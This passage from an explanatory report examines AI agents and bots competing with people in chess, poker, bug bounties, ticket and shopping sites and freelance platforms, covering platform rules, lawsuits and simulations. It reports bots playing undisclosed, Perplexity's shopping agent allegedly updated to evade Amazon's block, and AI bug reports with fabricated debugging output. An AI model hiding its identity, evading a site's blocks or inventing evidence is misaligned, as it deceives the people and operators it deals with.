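After the game, the person's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the score predicted from the two ratings, here 0.50. If K is 32, a loss lowers the person's rating by 16 points. The person nearly always loses, with an average score of 0.006, so the average change is 32 × (0.006 − 0.50), or about −15.8 points per game. If the bot's account had been rated at its true strength of 2400, a loss would have lowered the person's rating by about 0.2 points, and the average change would have been zero.

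A single loss of this kind doesn't matter much. It leaves the person slightly underrated, so they do a little better than the system expects against ordinary opponents and, on average, win back half of the 16 points in about 15 games. But if one game in ten is against a new bot of this strength, the person's rating settles about 38 points too low. These losses happen most often to people near the rating at which new accounts start, and to those the bot meets as it climbs. If they happened to everyone equally, the order of the rankings would barely change.

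If K is the same for everyone, each point the bot gains is a point one of these people loses. A bot that always plays opponents at its own rating needs about 68 games to get from 1500 to 2300, and takes 800 points from other players in the process. If the site closes the account and the operator opens a new one, the next climb takes another 800 points from people.

Real sites can soften the effect. Lichess and Chess.com use versions of Glicko, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A result against a new account counts for less because that account's rating is still uncertain. Sites can also refund points after they catch a cheat, and Chess.com may do this for affected players, according to a member, Iam_SakshiX, in *Do I need to know about fair play on Chess.com?* A refund restores the lost points, but it doesn't undo the later games in which the site matched the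 player with opponents of the wrong strength.

### Poker for money

In online poker, people lose money rather than rating points to hidden bots. Players bet against each other and the site, or "room", takes a fee from the pots, so a strong bot's winnings come from the other players.

Disclosing bots wouldn't work well in online poker, because people who saw a strong bot at their table would probably leave. The main commercial poker rooms ban both bots and real-time assistance, which is software that tells a human player what to do during a hand. The second ban matters because a person can click the buttons while a program makes every decision.

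AI has been able to beat elite poker professionals since at least 2019, when Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, did so at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. Over 10,000 hands, it won about five big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets a table's stakes, and players usually measure their win rates in it.

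A hidden bot that wins at the same rate at a table with a $2 big blind would make 5 × $2 = $10 per 100 hands. If it played four tables at once, at 75 hands an hour each, it would play 300 hands and make $30 an hour. Playing 12 hours a day for 30 days, it would make $10,800, and an operator with 20 such accounts would make $216,000 a month. The other players would lose somewhat more than this in total, because win rates are normally calculated after the room takes its fees.

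Hardly any of the bot's opponents would notice their losses to it. With five opponents at the table, each loses an average of about $2 per 100 hands to the bot, or $200 over 10,000 hands. Luck commonly moves a player's results by around $1,800 in either direction over that many hands, so someone who has lost $200 to a bot can't tell from their own results and may well have won money overall. The poker room can see the pattern because it has records of every hand the account has played.

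Players sometimes find networks of bots by pooling their records. In 2015, members of a poker forum noticed that a group of PokerStars accounts had nearly identical statistics in Omaha, a relative of hold'em. They estimated that the suspected bots had won about $1.5 million. In 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek's Kit Chellel traced another network to students in the Siberian city of Omsk who had turned their poker bots into a business.

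Poker rooms occasionally publish results from their own investigations. In 2019 partypoker reported that it had closed 277 bot accounts over several months and returned about $735,000 to players, or roughly $2,650 per account. In 2020 GGPoker banned 40 accounts for using real-time assistance and confiscated about $1.2 million to compensate other players, or about $29,000 per account. The stakes may have been very different, so the higher average doesn't show that assisted players do more harm than bots. Both figures are several years old and cover only the accounts that the rooms caught.

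Poker rooms generally look for accounts that play too consistently, keep inhuman hours or make decisions too similar to one another's. They also investigate complaints from players. They can miss bots or mistake people for them, and an honest winner who is wrongly flagged can lose a large balance.

Refunding money is harder than refunding rating points. A poker room can confiscate only what is still in the account, so a bot operator who withdraws winnings every week leaves little to return unless the room pays from its own funds. The room must also decide how to divide the money. Dividing it in proportion to each player's losses to the bots is reasonable, but it can't compensate someone who ran out of money and stopped playing.

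Poker rooms also have mixed incentives. A bot pays fees like any other player and helps keep tables full at quiet times, so a room loses income when it closes a bot's account. But people will leave a room if they think it is full of bots. Publishing the totals for closed accounts and refunds may reassure them, although they also learn from a large total how many bots they had been playing.

### Research agents that played unannounced

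Researchers have also had AI agents play people without identifying the agents in each match, to measure how they did against people playing normally. Opponents who know they face a program may look for its weaknesses. Jaxcalibur's developer, for example, thinks that the bot can be predictable and that it doesn't fully understand how to make an opponent run out of moves. An opponent who knew this and recognized Jaxcalibur's account could plan for it.

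In 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, in ranked games in Europe. Blizzard, the game's publisher, let players opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar through the game's menu, and they could opt out later. Nobody told those who opted in which opponent was AlphaStar. Wins and losses counted towards their ratings as usual. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, with each of the game's three playable races, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

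With this design, DeepMind got players' real consent while losing little scientific value. Players who opted in knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar, and they may have been more curious about AI or more alert to odd play than the average player. DeepMind's results could therefore differ a little from those it would have gotten with players who didn't know they might face an AI.

The people who played Meta's Cicero in the Diplomacy league in 2022 had much less say, with only webDiplomacy's general notice that the site took part in AI research. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta's researchers found no message during the games suggesting that a player thought Cicero was an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards about one of its accounts.

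Whether a general notice is enough for consent is a separate question, but StarCraft players could avoid AI opponents by not opting in, while Diplomacy players would have had to leave the league. The Diplomacy players also had no particular reason to think they should leave.

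## Bug bounties: HackerOne's separate leaderboards

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws in its products and pays for valid reports, usually more for serious flaws. If several people report the same flaw, normally only the first gets paid, so bug hunters race each other even though they don't play head-to-head as chess and poker players do. HackerOne, the largest bug bounty platform, runs these programmes for other organisations, though many of the programmes pay nothing. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the makers of an AI hacking tool, covers 590 programmes, of which 292 offered money.

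Hunters also earn reputation points for valid reports, and HackerOne ranks them on public leaderboards, worldwide and by country. A high reputation is worth some money too, since according to HackerOne it makes a hunter eligible for invitations to private programmes, where there are usually fewer rivals.

### How an AI agent reached the top

HackerOne formally admitted AI agents, which it calls "hackbots", in February 2025. Under the conditions its co-founder Prins set out in *Welcome, Hackbots*, an agent has to follow HackerOne's rules and those of each programme, and its operator is responsible for what it does. A human expert must investigate and confirm every flaw before submitting it, so agents cannot work fully autonomously "yet". Operators earn the same bounties as anyone else.

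By June 2025 an agent built by the startup XBOW led HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the agent's total at nearly 1,060 reports. In the previous 90 days, programme owners had rated 54 of its findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so about a third were critical or high. Prins said tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* gives the agent's score as around 17, apparently on HackerOne's impact scale of 1 to 50.

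XBOW's own figures don't support its statement that programme owners had confirmed every submission. Owners had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid. A further 208 reports were duplicates, 209 were only "informative" and 36 were not applicable, while most of the rest were awaiting a decision. Duplicates are usually real flaws that someone else reported first.

XBOW describes its agent as needing no human input, but people did quite a lot to support it. Staff built a system for picking promising targets and sorted out some of the programmes' rules by hand. They still made mistakes, and one programme removed XBOW because it didn't allow automatic scanners. For each target, someone supplied a web address and sometimes login details. The agent then worked alone, and automated "validators" checked its findings, for example by opening a page in a browser to see whether injected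 code ran. XBOW's security team then reviewed each report, as HackerOne required. Without knowing how many findings the reviewers rejected, it is hard to say how much they contributed to the agent's record. At the time, the agent's bounties didn't cover its running costs.

### Equal pay, separate rankings

In August 2025 HackerOne began to distinguish individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives" on its leaderboard. Prins explained in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that the company wanted to show viewers more clearly how people and groups had achieved their results. XBOW's agent had just come first worldwide for the second quarter. XBOW then stopped trying to climb the rankings and turned to testing customers' software before release, according to Waisman's *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025).

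HackerOne did not set separate payments for AI and human findings. A few weeks earlier, Prins had advised clients in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* to reconsider any ban on "automated testing" and to judge findings by their quality, not by how they were found. This suits a competition in which the client is buying the findings. A lower rate for AI findings would also give operators a financial reason to pass them off as human work, which equal pay avoids.

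Few clients seem to have taken the advice. By pwnkit's count in May 2026, 131 of the 590 programmes banned automation, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 didn't mention it and only two expressly allowed it. The count is rough because pwnkit sorted the policies by searching for words such as "scanner" and "automated", and some bans may be aimed at older scanning software. Still, a client's programme may exclude an AI agent that HackerOne has admitted.

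Separating only the rankings works better for bug hunting than for chess, where it doesn't restore the rating points that people lose to bots. A bug hunter's reputation doesn't fall when an AI agent does well, so hiding the agents leaves people ranked much as they would have been without them. The exception is when an agent is first to report a flaw that a person might otherwise have found, earning the points and the money.

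### Company or AI?

Critics of the original leaderboard had complained that it compared a company's tool with individual people. Prins gave much the same reason for the split, telling CyberScoop that XBOW was "a company, it's not just one person", with several people and venture funding behind it. He also said that lots of hackers use AI. By this reasoning, the relevant difference is between companies and individuals. Yet the name "AI-powered collectives" suggested that AI mattered too, and HackerOne's announcement contrasted human impact with "bot-driven contributions".

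HackerOne has since chosen to separate members by how they are organised. Its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) define a commercial member without mentioning AI. The definition covers any company, anyone acting on a company's behalf, and anyone a third party pays to take part, apart from the usual bounties. It exempts individuals who collaborate, and a lone researcher who has set up a company only to receive bounties.

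The leaderboard now shows individuals by default, and viewers can switch to businesses or to a combined list. HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* confirms that AI agents cannot be registered separately. A consultancy that uses no AI therefore belongs on the same list as XBOW, while a researcher who runs a dozen agents alone counts as an individual. HackerOne hopes the business label will make "AI-enabled or organization-backed participation more visible", but the label reliably identifies only organisations.

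Whether the researcher in the spare room belongs on the individual leaderboard depends on what the list is for. If it is meant to show what people can do unaided, the researcher doesn't belong on it, but few of the others may either. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 85% of researchers said they were actively building their AI skills (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). If the list is meant to help clients decide whom to invite, the quality of the researcher's reports matters much more than their tools.

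Researchers who can't afford to run a dozen agents have a fair complaint, though it is as much about money as about AI. AtCoder's idea of giving every entrant the same AI credit would be hard to apply to bug bounties, because researchers work for months on their own computers with whatever tools they like.

HackerOne can also check whether someone is acting for a company much more easily than whether they use AI. A rule based on AI use would depend almost entirely on what researchers chose to disclose. A business has to give its legal name and place of registration, and the account's owner must verify their identity every year. An XBOW employee can't get onto the individual list by opening a personal account for the company's work, because anyone acting for a company counts as a commercial member. HackerOne can suspend accounts that it reasonably suspects of hiding a link to a company.

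### curl asks about AI

curl, a free program for transferring data, tried asking them. It is built into so many devices and services that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates there are up to 30 billion copies in use. Its bounty paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In May 2025 Stenberg was receiving so many worthless AI reports that he added a compulsory question about whether the reporter had used AI. In the post announcing it, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI's help.

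According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), reporters admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. They had little reason to be honest, because Stenberg had promised a stream of follow-up questions to anyone who said yes and was instantly banning people whose reports he judged to be AI slop. The bans didn't work well either, since a banned person could open a new account the next day.

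The worst reports took a long time to dismiss. One described a supposed flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function it named did not exist, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports revealing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

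curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. Stenberg thought people had been sending the reports for the money, but an early look at the data suggested that stopping payment might not make much difference. In March curl returned to HackerOne to receive reports, and by April he was describing a very different situation in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them made with some help from AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI.

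Stenberg, posting as bagder, attributed the better quality to changes in tooling rather than to the end of the bounty, which had removed the reward for guessing: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". If curl had found a reliable way to exclude AI-assisted reports in 2025, it would have had to drop the rule within a year or miss most of the flaws people were now reporting. Even good reports take time to handle, though, and Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project.

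### What other programmes did

The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded scheme on HackerOne, began paying for flaws in widely used open-source software in 2013, with 80% of each reward going to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw. It paused new submissions on 27 March 2026 because, as HackerOne (2026) explained, AI-assisted research was finding more real flaws than the projects, many of them run by volunteers, could fix. Separating AI agents from people would not have helped, because the projects have to fix a flaw whoever found it.

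Google went further and stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to an InfoWorld article cited in Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, instead restricted people with no record of good reports. After receiving more than 30 reports in the month to mid-January, it began to require a minimum accuracy score on HackerOne. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) directs newcomers without a score to contact its security team on Slack.

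GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bug bounty into a public scheme and a private one in July, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). It too was dealing with a flood of AI reports, but GitHub wrote in *Raising the bar* that "the tools don't matter", the same view HackerOne takes of AI.

Rules based on past reports can keep out careless AI users without anyone having to detect AI. But they also make it harder for honest beginners, who have no record yet, to build one. An established researcher who starts submitting unchecked AI reports can also get through until their score drops.

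### HackerOne's position in late 2026

HackerOne received more reports between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter, 130% more than a year before. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the change to February and calls January 2026 part of a "human-only submission era". That can't be literally true, since the AI agent XBOW had led the rankings the previous summer and the curl project had been complaining about AI reports for months. But the volume seems to have started rising steeply in February.

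Anyone who wants to report to a paying programme must now verify their identity, which should make it harder to return under a new name after a ban. The ban on fully autonomous submission remains, and HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* no longer includes the word "yet". Someone who sends large numbers of poor or unverified reports gets a final warning for the first offence, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third.

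HackerOne lets its own AI agents reject a person's report without human approval, but it requires a person to check the findings of researchers' agents before they are submitted. HackerOne's agents handle close to half of all reports and close those that are clearly spam, duplicates or irrelevant. Lee writes that they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it.

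Bounties are still the same for people and AI agents. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. That figure doesn't separate payments to individuals from payments to businesses. Sprague expects routine flaws to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. That would hurt people who make a living from many small reports, even if they now rank higher on a leaderboard without businesses.

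Many researchers are moving to flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Sprague thinks people still have an advantage there, but she wouldn't predict how long it will last.

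## Shopping and ticket sites: software that buys ahead of people

Fans lose concert tickets to resellers' software much as bug hunters lose a bounty when someone else reports the flaw first. Suppose a site has 1,000 tickets and receives 4,000 requests, one from each fan. If it draws the winners at random, each fan has a 1,000 / 4,000 = 25% chance. If resellers' software adds 6,000 requests, that chance falls to 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%. On average, fans then get 400 tickets and resellers get 600, which they can sell to disappointed fans at a higher price. If the site sells tickets in order of arrival instead, fast software could take all 1,000.

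Labelling the 6,000 requests would help the fans only if the site used the labels to remove them.

### The BOTS Act

The US Congress tried to deal with this problem in the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act. The law forbids anyone to bypass a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. According to *Better Online Ticket Sales Act*, a summary by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, people also may not resell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the violation, could have controlled it or should have known about it. The law covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues with more than 200 seats.

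The Act prohibits getting around purchase limits and other controls but, despite its name, doesn't ban bots. A broker whose staff click through hundreds of accounts to evade a purchase limit may break it without using any software. A bot that keeps to the limits and bypasses no controls doesn't break it. Unlike some other laws, the Act doesn't require bots to identify themselves.

The FTC first used the BOTS Act in January 2021, against three groups of ticket sellers that had resold tickets for an estimated $26.1 million. The proposed settlement set penalties of $31.6 million but suspended all except $3.7 million because the sellers couldn't pay the full amount, according to The Verge Today's *Ftc ticket scalping bots act first fine*. The remaining penalty was about a seventh of their resale revenue.

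Enforcement then lapsed for several years. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously, according to National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act*. In August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, accusing it of evading purchase limits for events including Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. The National Consumers League, which welcomed the suit, said it was only the second time in nearly a decade that the FTC had enforced the Act. Elite Events, a Georgia broker, has agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims that it used automated software and fake accounts, according to Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*.

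Key Investment Group denies using bots. Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025) reports that the company had already sued the FTC in July, arguing that the agency meant to use the Act to shut down ticket resale altogether. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case, reasoning that the Act covers more than bots, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The next month the FTC asked the judge to reconsider his decision to let a constitutional challenge to the case proceed.

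S. 196, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would add automated purchasing software to the Act by name, but would forbid it only when it gets around a site's posted rules on the order of purchases.

### An agent that buys one ticket

A fan's AI agent may look much like a reseller's bot to a ticket site, but it can affect other fans quite differently. Suppose the 6,000 extra requests come from agents that each act for a different person who wants to see the show. Everyone's chance is still 10%, simply because 10,000 people want 1,000 tickets. If the requests instead come from 60 resellers with 100 accounts each, every reseller can expect to get ten tickets.

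Honest fans could still end up in an arms race. If each of the original 4,000 fans had an agent that entered the draw three times, nobody would gain anything on average. But a fan who entered once while the others entered three times would have about an 8% chance instead of 25%. A site can prevent this by limiting each person to one entry, with or without an agent, if it can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

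A fan's agent might also break the BOTS Act while buying a single ticket. If a site protects its queue with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, an agent that solves it may be getting around an access control. The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover this, although the FTC's published cases concern brokers.

Most things people buy online are much less scarce. An agent that orders a toothbrush on Amazon doesn't stop anyone else from buying one, so other shoppers have little reason to object. The main conflict is between the shop and the company that makes the agent.

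### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself through the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to each website it visits, but Perplexity chose not to do this. In the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) wrote that this choice was "at the core of the dispute" and that the string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, so Perplexity had good reason to expect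 that Amazon would block a labelled agent.

In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon said it required all AI agents to "act transparently", according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to Perplexity's Assistant. The complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to evade it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string.

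Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that its agent acts for the user. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop.

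Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, telling the appeal court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of Amazon's tools, Buy For Me, lets people buy other brands' goods inside Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out, though its security concerns may still be valid.

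In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon while the case continued. The appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, soon put that order on hold and set it aside on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. He also noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping the agent gain access.

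The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could hurt Amazon's reputation. Smith thought this harm rather abstract and doubted that customers would blame the Assistant much, since they had chosen to use it.

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it does not create a new legal regime for AI agents and that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents' access, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

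Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. The evening before, Amazon had also started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent couldn't see people's passwords.

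In its statement on Muse, Amazon said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Under that standard, an agent that identified itself would still have to leave if Amazon told it to. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). No court appears to have issued another ruling in the Perplexity case by early December.

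### eBay's ban and its alternatives

eBay has changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents", according to Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*. Under such a rule, an agent that identifies itself as one is admitting that its user has broken the agreement. The ban therefore gives operators who ignore it a strong reason to hide.

Rinehart gives practical reasons for letting sites refuse agents. Existing shops were designed for people, who shop slowly, but anyone can run many copies of an agent at once. A shop that can't recognise agents will also struggle to find the one that is overloading its pages or behaving strangely.

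Most retailers have not followed eBay. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, requires buy-for-me agents to have a person review the order. Google has worked with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart to develop a shared standard for agents and shops. Agents have more reason to identify themselves to shops that have agreed to serve them. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argue that people have a right to use such agents, but one of their conditions is that the agents identify themselves. Users would lose much less by meeting that condition if shops couldn't use that identification as grounds for a ban.

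### What sellers could do with a label

A seller that recognises an AI agent could block it, charge it more, show it a different selection or make cancellation harder. It could also offer a discount if it expected the agent to compare every rival's price. Simulations give some idea of what sellers might gain from knowing an agent's habits.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform with six sellers of products that differ in quality. The AI buyer was a formula, not a working model. It gave each product a score,

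U = αq − βp + B,

where q is quality, p is price, and α and β set how much each matters. B adds undeserved points for such things as a high position on the page, a badge or persuasive wording. The buyer was more likely to choose products with higher scores. Affonso based these biases on tests of real AI models. In one of them Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time.

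The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso repeated the simulation 100 times. Affonso measured consumer benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It averaged 0.303 when nobody exploited the buyer, and fell by 37.1%, to 0.191, when the platform and sellers both learned. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products earned higher margins and could afford more persuasive descriptions.

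Most of the difference came from how the platform ranked products. With the ranking rule held fixed, sellers' learning helped consumers as long as quality still counted for about a third of the ranking, but hurt them badly when the platform ranked products only by what sellers paid.

Every buyer in this simulation was an AI, so the platform could learn the AI's habits from its sales without any labels. On a site where most customers are people, filling the top positions with poor products would drive many of them away. Labeling agents would let the platform keep a good ranking for people and sell the top positions on the pages that agents see. Hiding the label will probably protect the agents' users less as agents become a larger share of customers.

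A better agent may still be vulnerable to this. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), a language model could choose one of two sellers' subscriptions or buy nothing. Each seller could set one of three markups and describe its fees in one of three ways, which gave 81 combinations. With a calculator, the model chose a best offer 84.00% of the time. When it had a verified total price for each offer instead of a calculator, it did so 68.57% of the time.

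Ning then calculated which strategies would be profitable for sellers against each type of buyer. In the worst case for consumers, the buyer with the calculator received a benefit of 32.92 units, compared with 53.06 for the buyer with verified totals. The buyer with the calculator made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes apparently gave sellers more reason to choose terms that were bad for consumers.

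This reversal is uncertain. When Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the sellers' problem again, the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 units, so the calculator could still be better. The sellers in this model also know which type of buyer they face. A label that names the agent's maker and version would give real sellers more of this information than one that only says "AI agent".

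Neither study compares labelled agents with unlabelled ones. They show that knowledge of a buyer's habits can be valuable, but not how much a label would add to that knowledge. Researchers could test this more directly by sending matched orders from the same agent to real shops, labelling half the orders, and comparing prices, product rankings and refusals.

### Shoppers without an assistant

Agents could also make shopping more expensive for people who don't have one. If agents avoid hidden fees, sellers may raise their basic prices to recover the money. People without agents would then pay both the higher prices and the fees.

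*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Cars cost about $70 a day, plus up to $15 for returning one without enough fuel and up to $12 for an extra unless the renter canceled it online. Half the renters received an AI assistant, which could cancel the extra once the renter approved its plan. A tenth never had one. Anyone who failed to book a car paid $120 for taxis.

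Renters with an assistant cancelled the extra in time on 97% of rentals, compared with 36% for renters without one. When sellers' prices and fees were fixed, the assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. When sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70 a day. About $3.70 of the $8.70 came from booking a car at all, which renters without an assistant often failed to do.

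Renters who never had an assistant paid an average of $0.38 a day more, with a margin of error of $0.94 either way, so the simulation showed no clear harm to them. Huang and Xiao had used a simpler model to forecast an increase of $3.60. But in the first ten of the 30 markets, these renters paid an average of $1.71 more, while in the other 20 they paid slightly less. The result also depended on which language model played the sellers and how they set fees.

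The simulated renters read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas between 0.1% and 1% of tracked online shoppers opened a software licence. The simulated renters then often failed to act on what they had read. The dollar figures are therefore weak evidence about real rental markets.

Sellers in this simulation never knew who had an assistant, so they couldn't offer agents different terms. They could make everyone cancel by phone, which cut the assisted renters' success rate to 13% at most. In a real market, this would also annoy customers without assistants. If agents carried labels, a seller could require phone calls only from customers who used them.

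We can also learn little about scarce goods from the simulation. Its sellers don't seem to run out of cars, so one renter's assistant doesn't take a car from another renter. When a site has only 1,000 tickets, a fan without an agent can end up without a ticket even if the price never changes.

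## Freelance and paid-task platforms: AI bidders and AI workers

A client who posts a small job online can read only so many proposals, so freelancers compete for the client's attention. On Upwork and Freelancer.com, they send the client a written proposal, usually with a price. On Fiverr, they mostly advertise services and wait for orders. Shahidi and colleagues expected AI agents to be adopted early on sites like Upwork, where clients must choose among a very large number of strangers.

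AI enters these markets in three ways. It can write a person's proposal, and perhaps also find the job and send the proposal. It can do the work under the account of the person the client hired. Or a seller can openly offer AI output. Someone might use AI for only the bid or only the work, so platforms need rules for both.

### Rules on AI-written bids

Upwork forbids automation that it hasn't approved. Under Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly*, even a browser extension that reloads a page on a timer can get an account restricted. Freelancers can apply for a key that gives their software approved access to the site, but they may not use it to spam proposals.

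Since 30 June 2026, Upwork has also let invited users connect outside AI agents to their accounts. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, these agents can search for jobs and draft proposals, but only the user can sign a contract or move money. Any proposal or message an agent writes must be labeled as AI-written for the recipient, and the user may not hide the label. The user is responsible for everything the agent does.

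Clients see the label while they can still act on it, but it applies only to agents connected through this scheme. A freelancer can paste a job description into a chatbot and copy the answer into Upwork's form. Upwork's assistant, Uma, also drafts proposals, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*.

Freelancer.com has offered an AI proposal writer to some paying members since April 2023. With one click, it writes a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that clients can't directly see who has used it.

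Freelancer.com also stops people from bidding if they send generic templates or the same text to several clients. Under *Bidding restriction due to low quality bids*, the restriction can last from a few minutes to months, and the freelancer can't appeal. This rule probably catches fewer careless bidders than it used to, because an AI tool can write a new, relevant proposal for every job, even if the freelancer hasn't read the listing.

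### Rules on AI-made work

Fiverr allows AI in every service category and doesn't generally require freelancers to disclose their tools. Clients who don't want AI have to say so before the order or at its start, and the freelancer must then comply. If a freelancer deceives a client about AI, Fiverr may refund the client in full and permanently suspend the freelancer's account.

Upwork puts more responsibility on the freelancer than Fiverr does. According to Eurofound, Upwork's terms have forbidden freelancers since September 2025 to present AI output as their own work, especially when the client has ruled out AI. If a designer delivers an AI-made logo without saying how they made it, Upwork's terms may be broken, depending on whether silence counts as presenting the logo as original work. On Fiverr, the designer has no general duty to mention AI unless the client raised it. Fiverr's approach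 suits clients who care only about the logo, but it gives little protection to those who would object to AI and didn't think to ask.

Fiverr limits autonomous work by expecting AI to support a freelancer's skill and effort, not replace them. In a dispute, it considers whether the freelancer made a meaningful contribution. This is hard to judge from a finished logo, for much the same reasons that the Atari Homebrew Awards couldn't work out how much of each game AI had made.

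In February 2025 Fiverr also began letting freelancers train AI models on their own work and sell the output at prices they set. *Fiverr now lets gig workers train AI on their own work* (2025) lists voiceover, songwriting, graphic design, copywriting and marketing among the categories. Clients know they are buying AI output, and the freelancer whose work trained the model gets paid. Even with that disclosure, a voice actor who doesn't sell AI output may lose orders to those who do.

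Little evidence exists on how clients of these platforms react to disclosed AI work. Researchers have tested in an experiment how disclosure affects what buyers will pay, but neither Upwork nor Fiverr seems to have published hiring or sales figures for labelled AI work.

### How AI bids crowd people out

Suppose a client receives 20 proposals, all from people, and reads 10 of them at random. Each person has a 50% chance of being read. If AI agents add 180 proposals and the client still reads 10 of the 200, that chance falls to 5%. Even terrible proposals can have this effect, because the client has to open them to find out that they are terrible.

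If every agent carried a label and the client skipped all labeled proposals, each person's chance would return to 50%. But if half of the agents hid their labels, the client would still face 110 proposals that seemed to come from people, and each person's chance would be about 9%.

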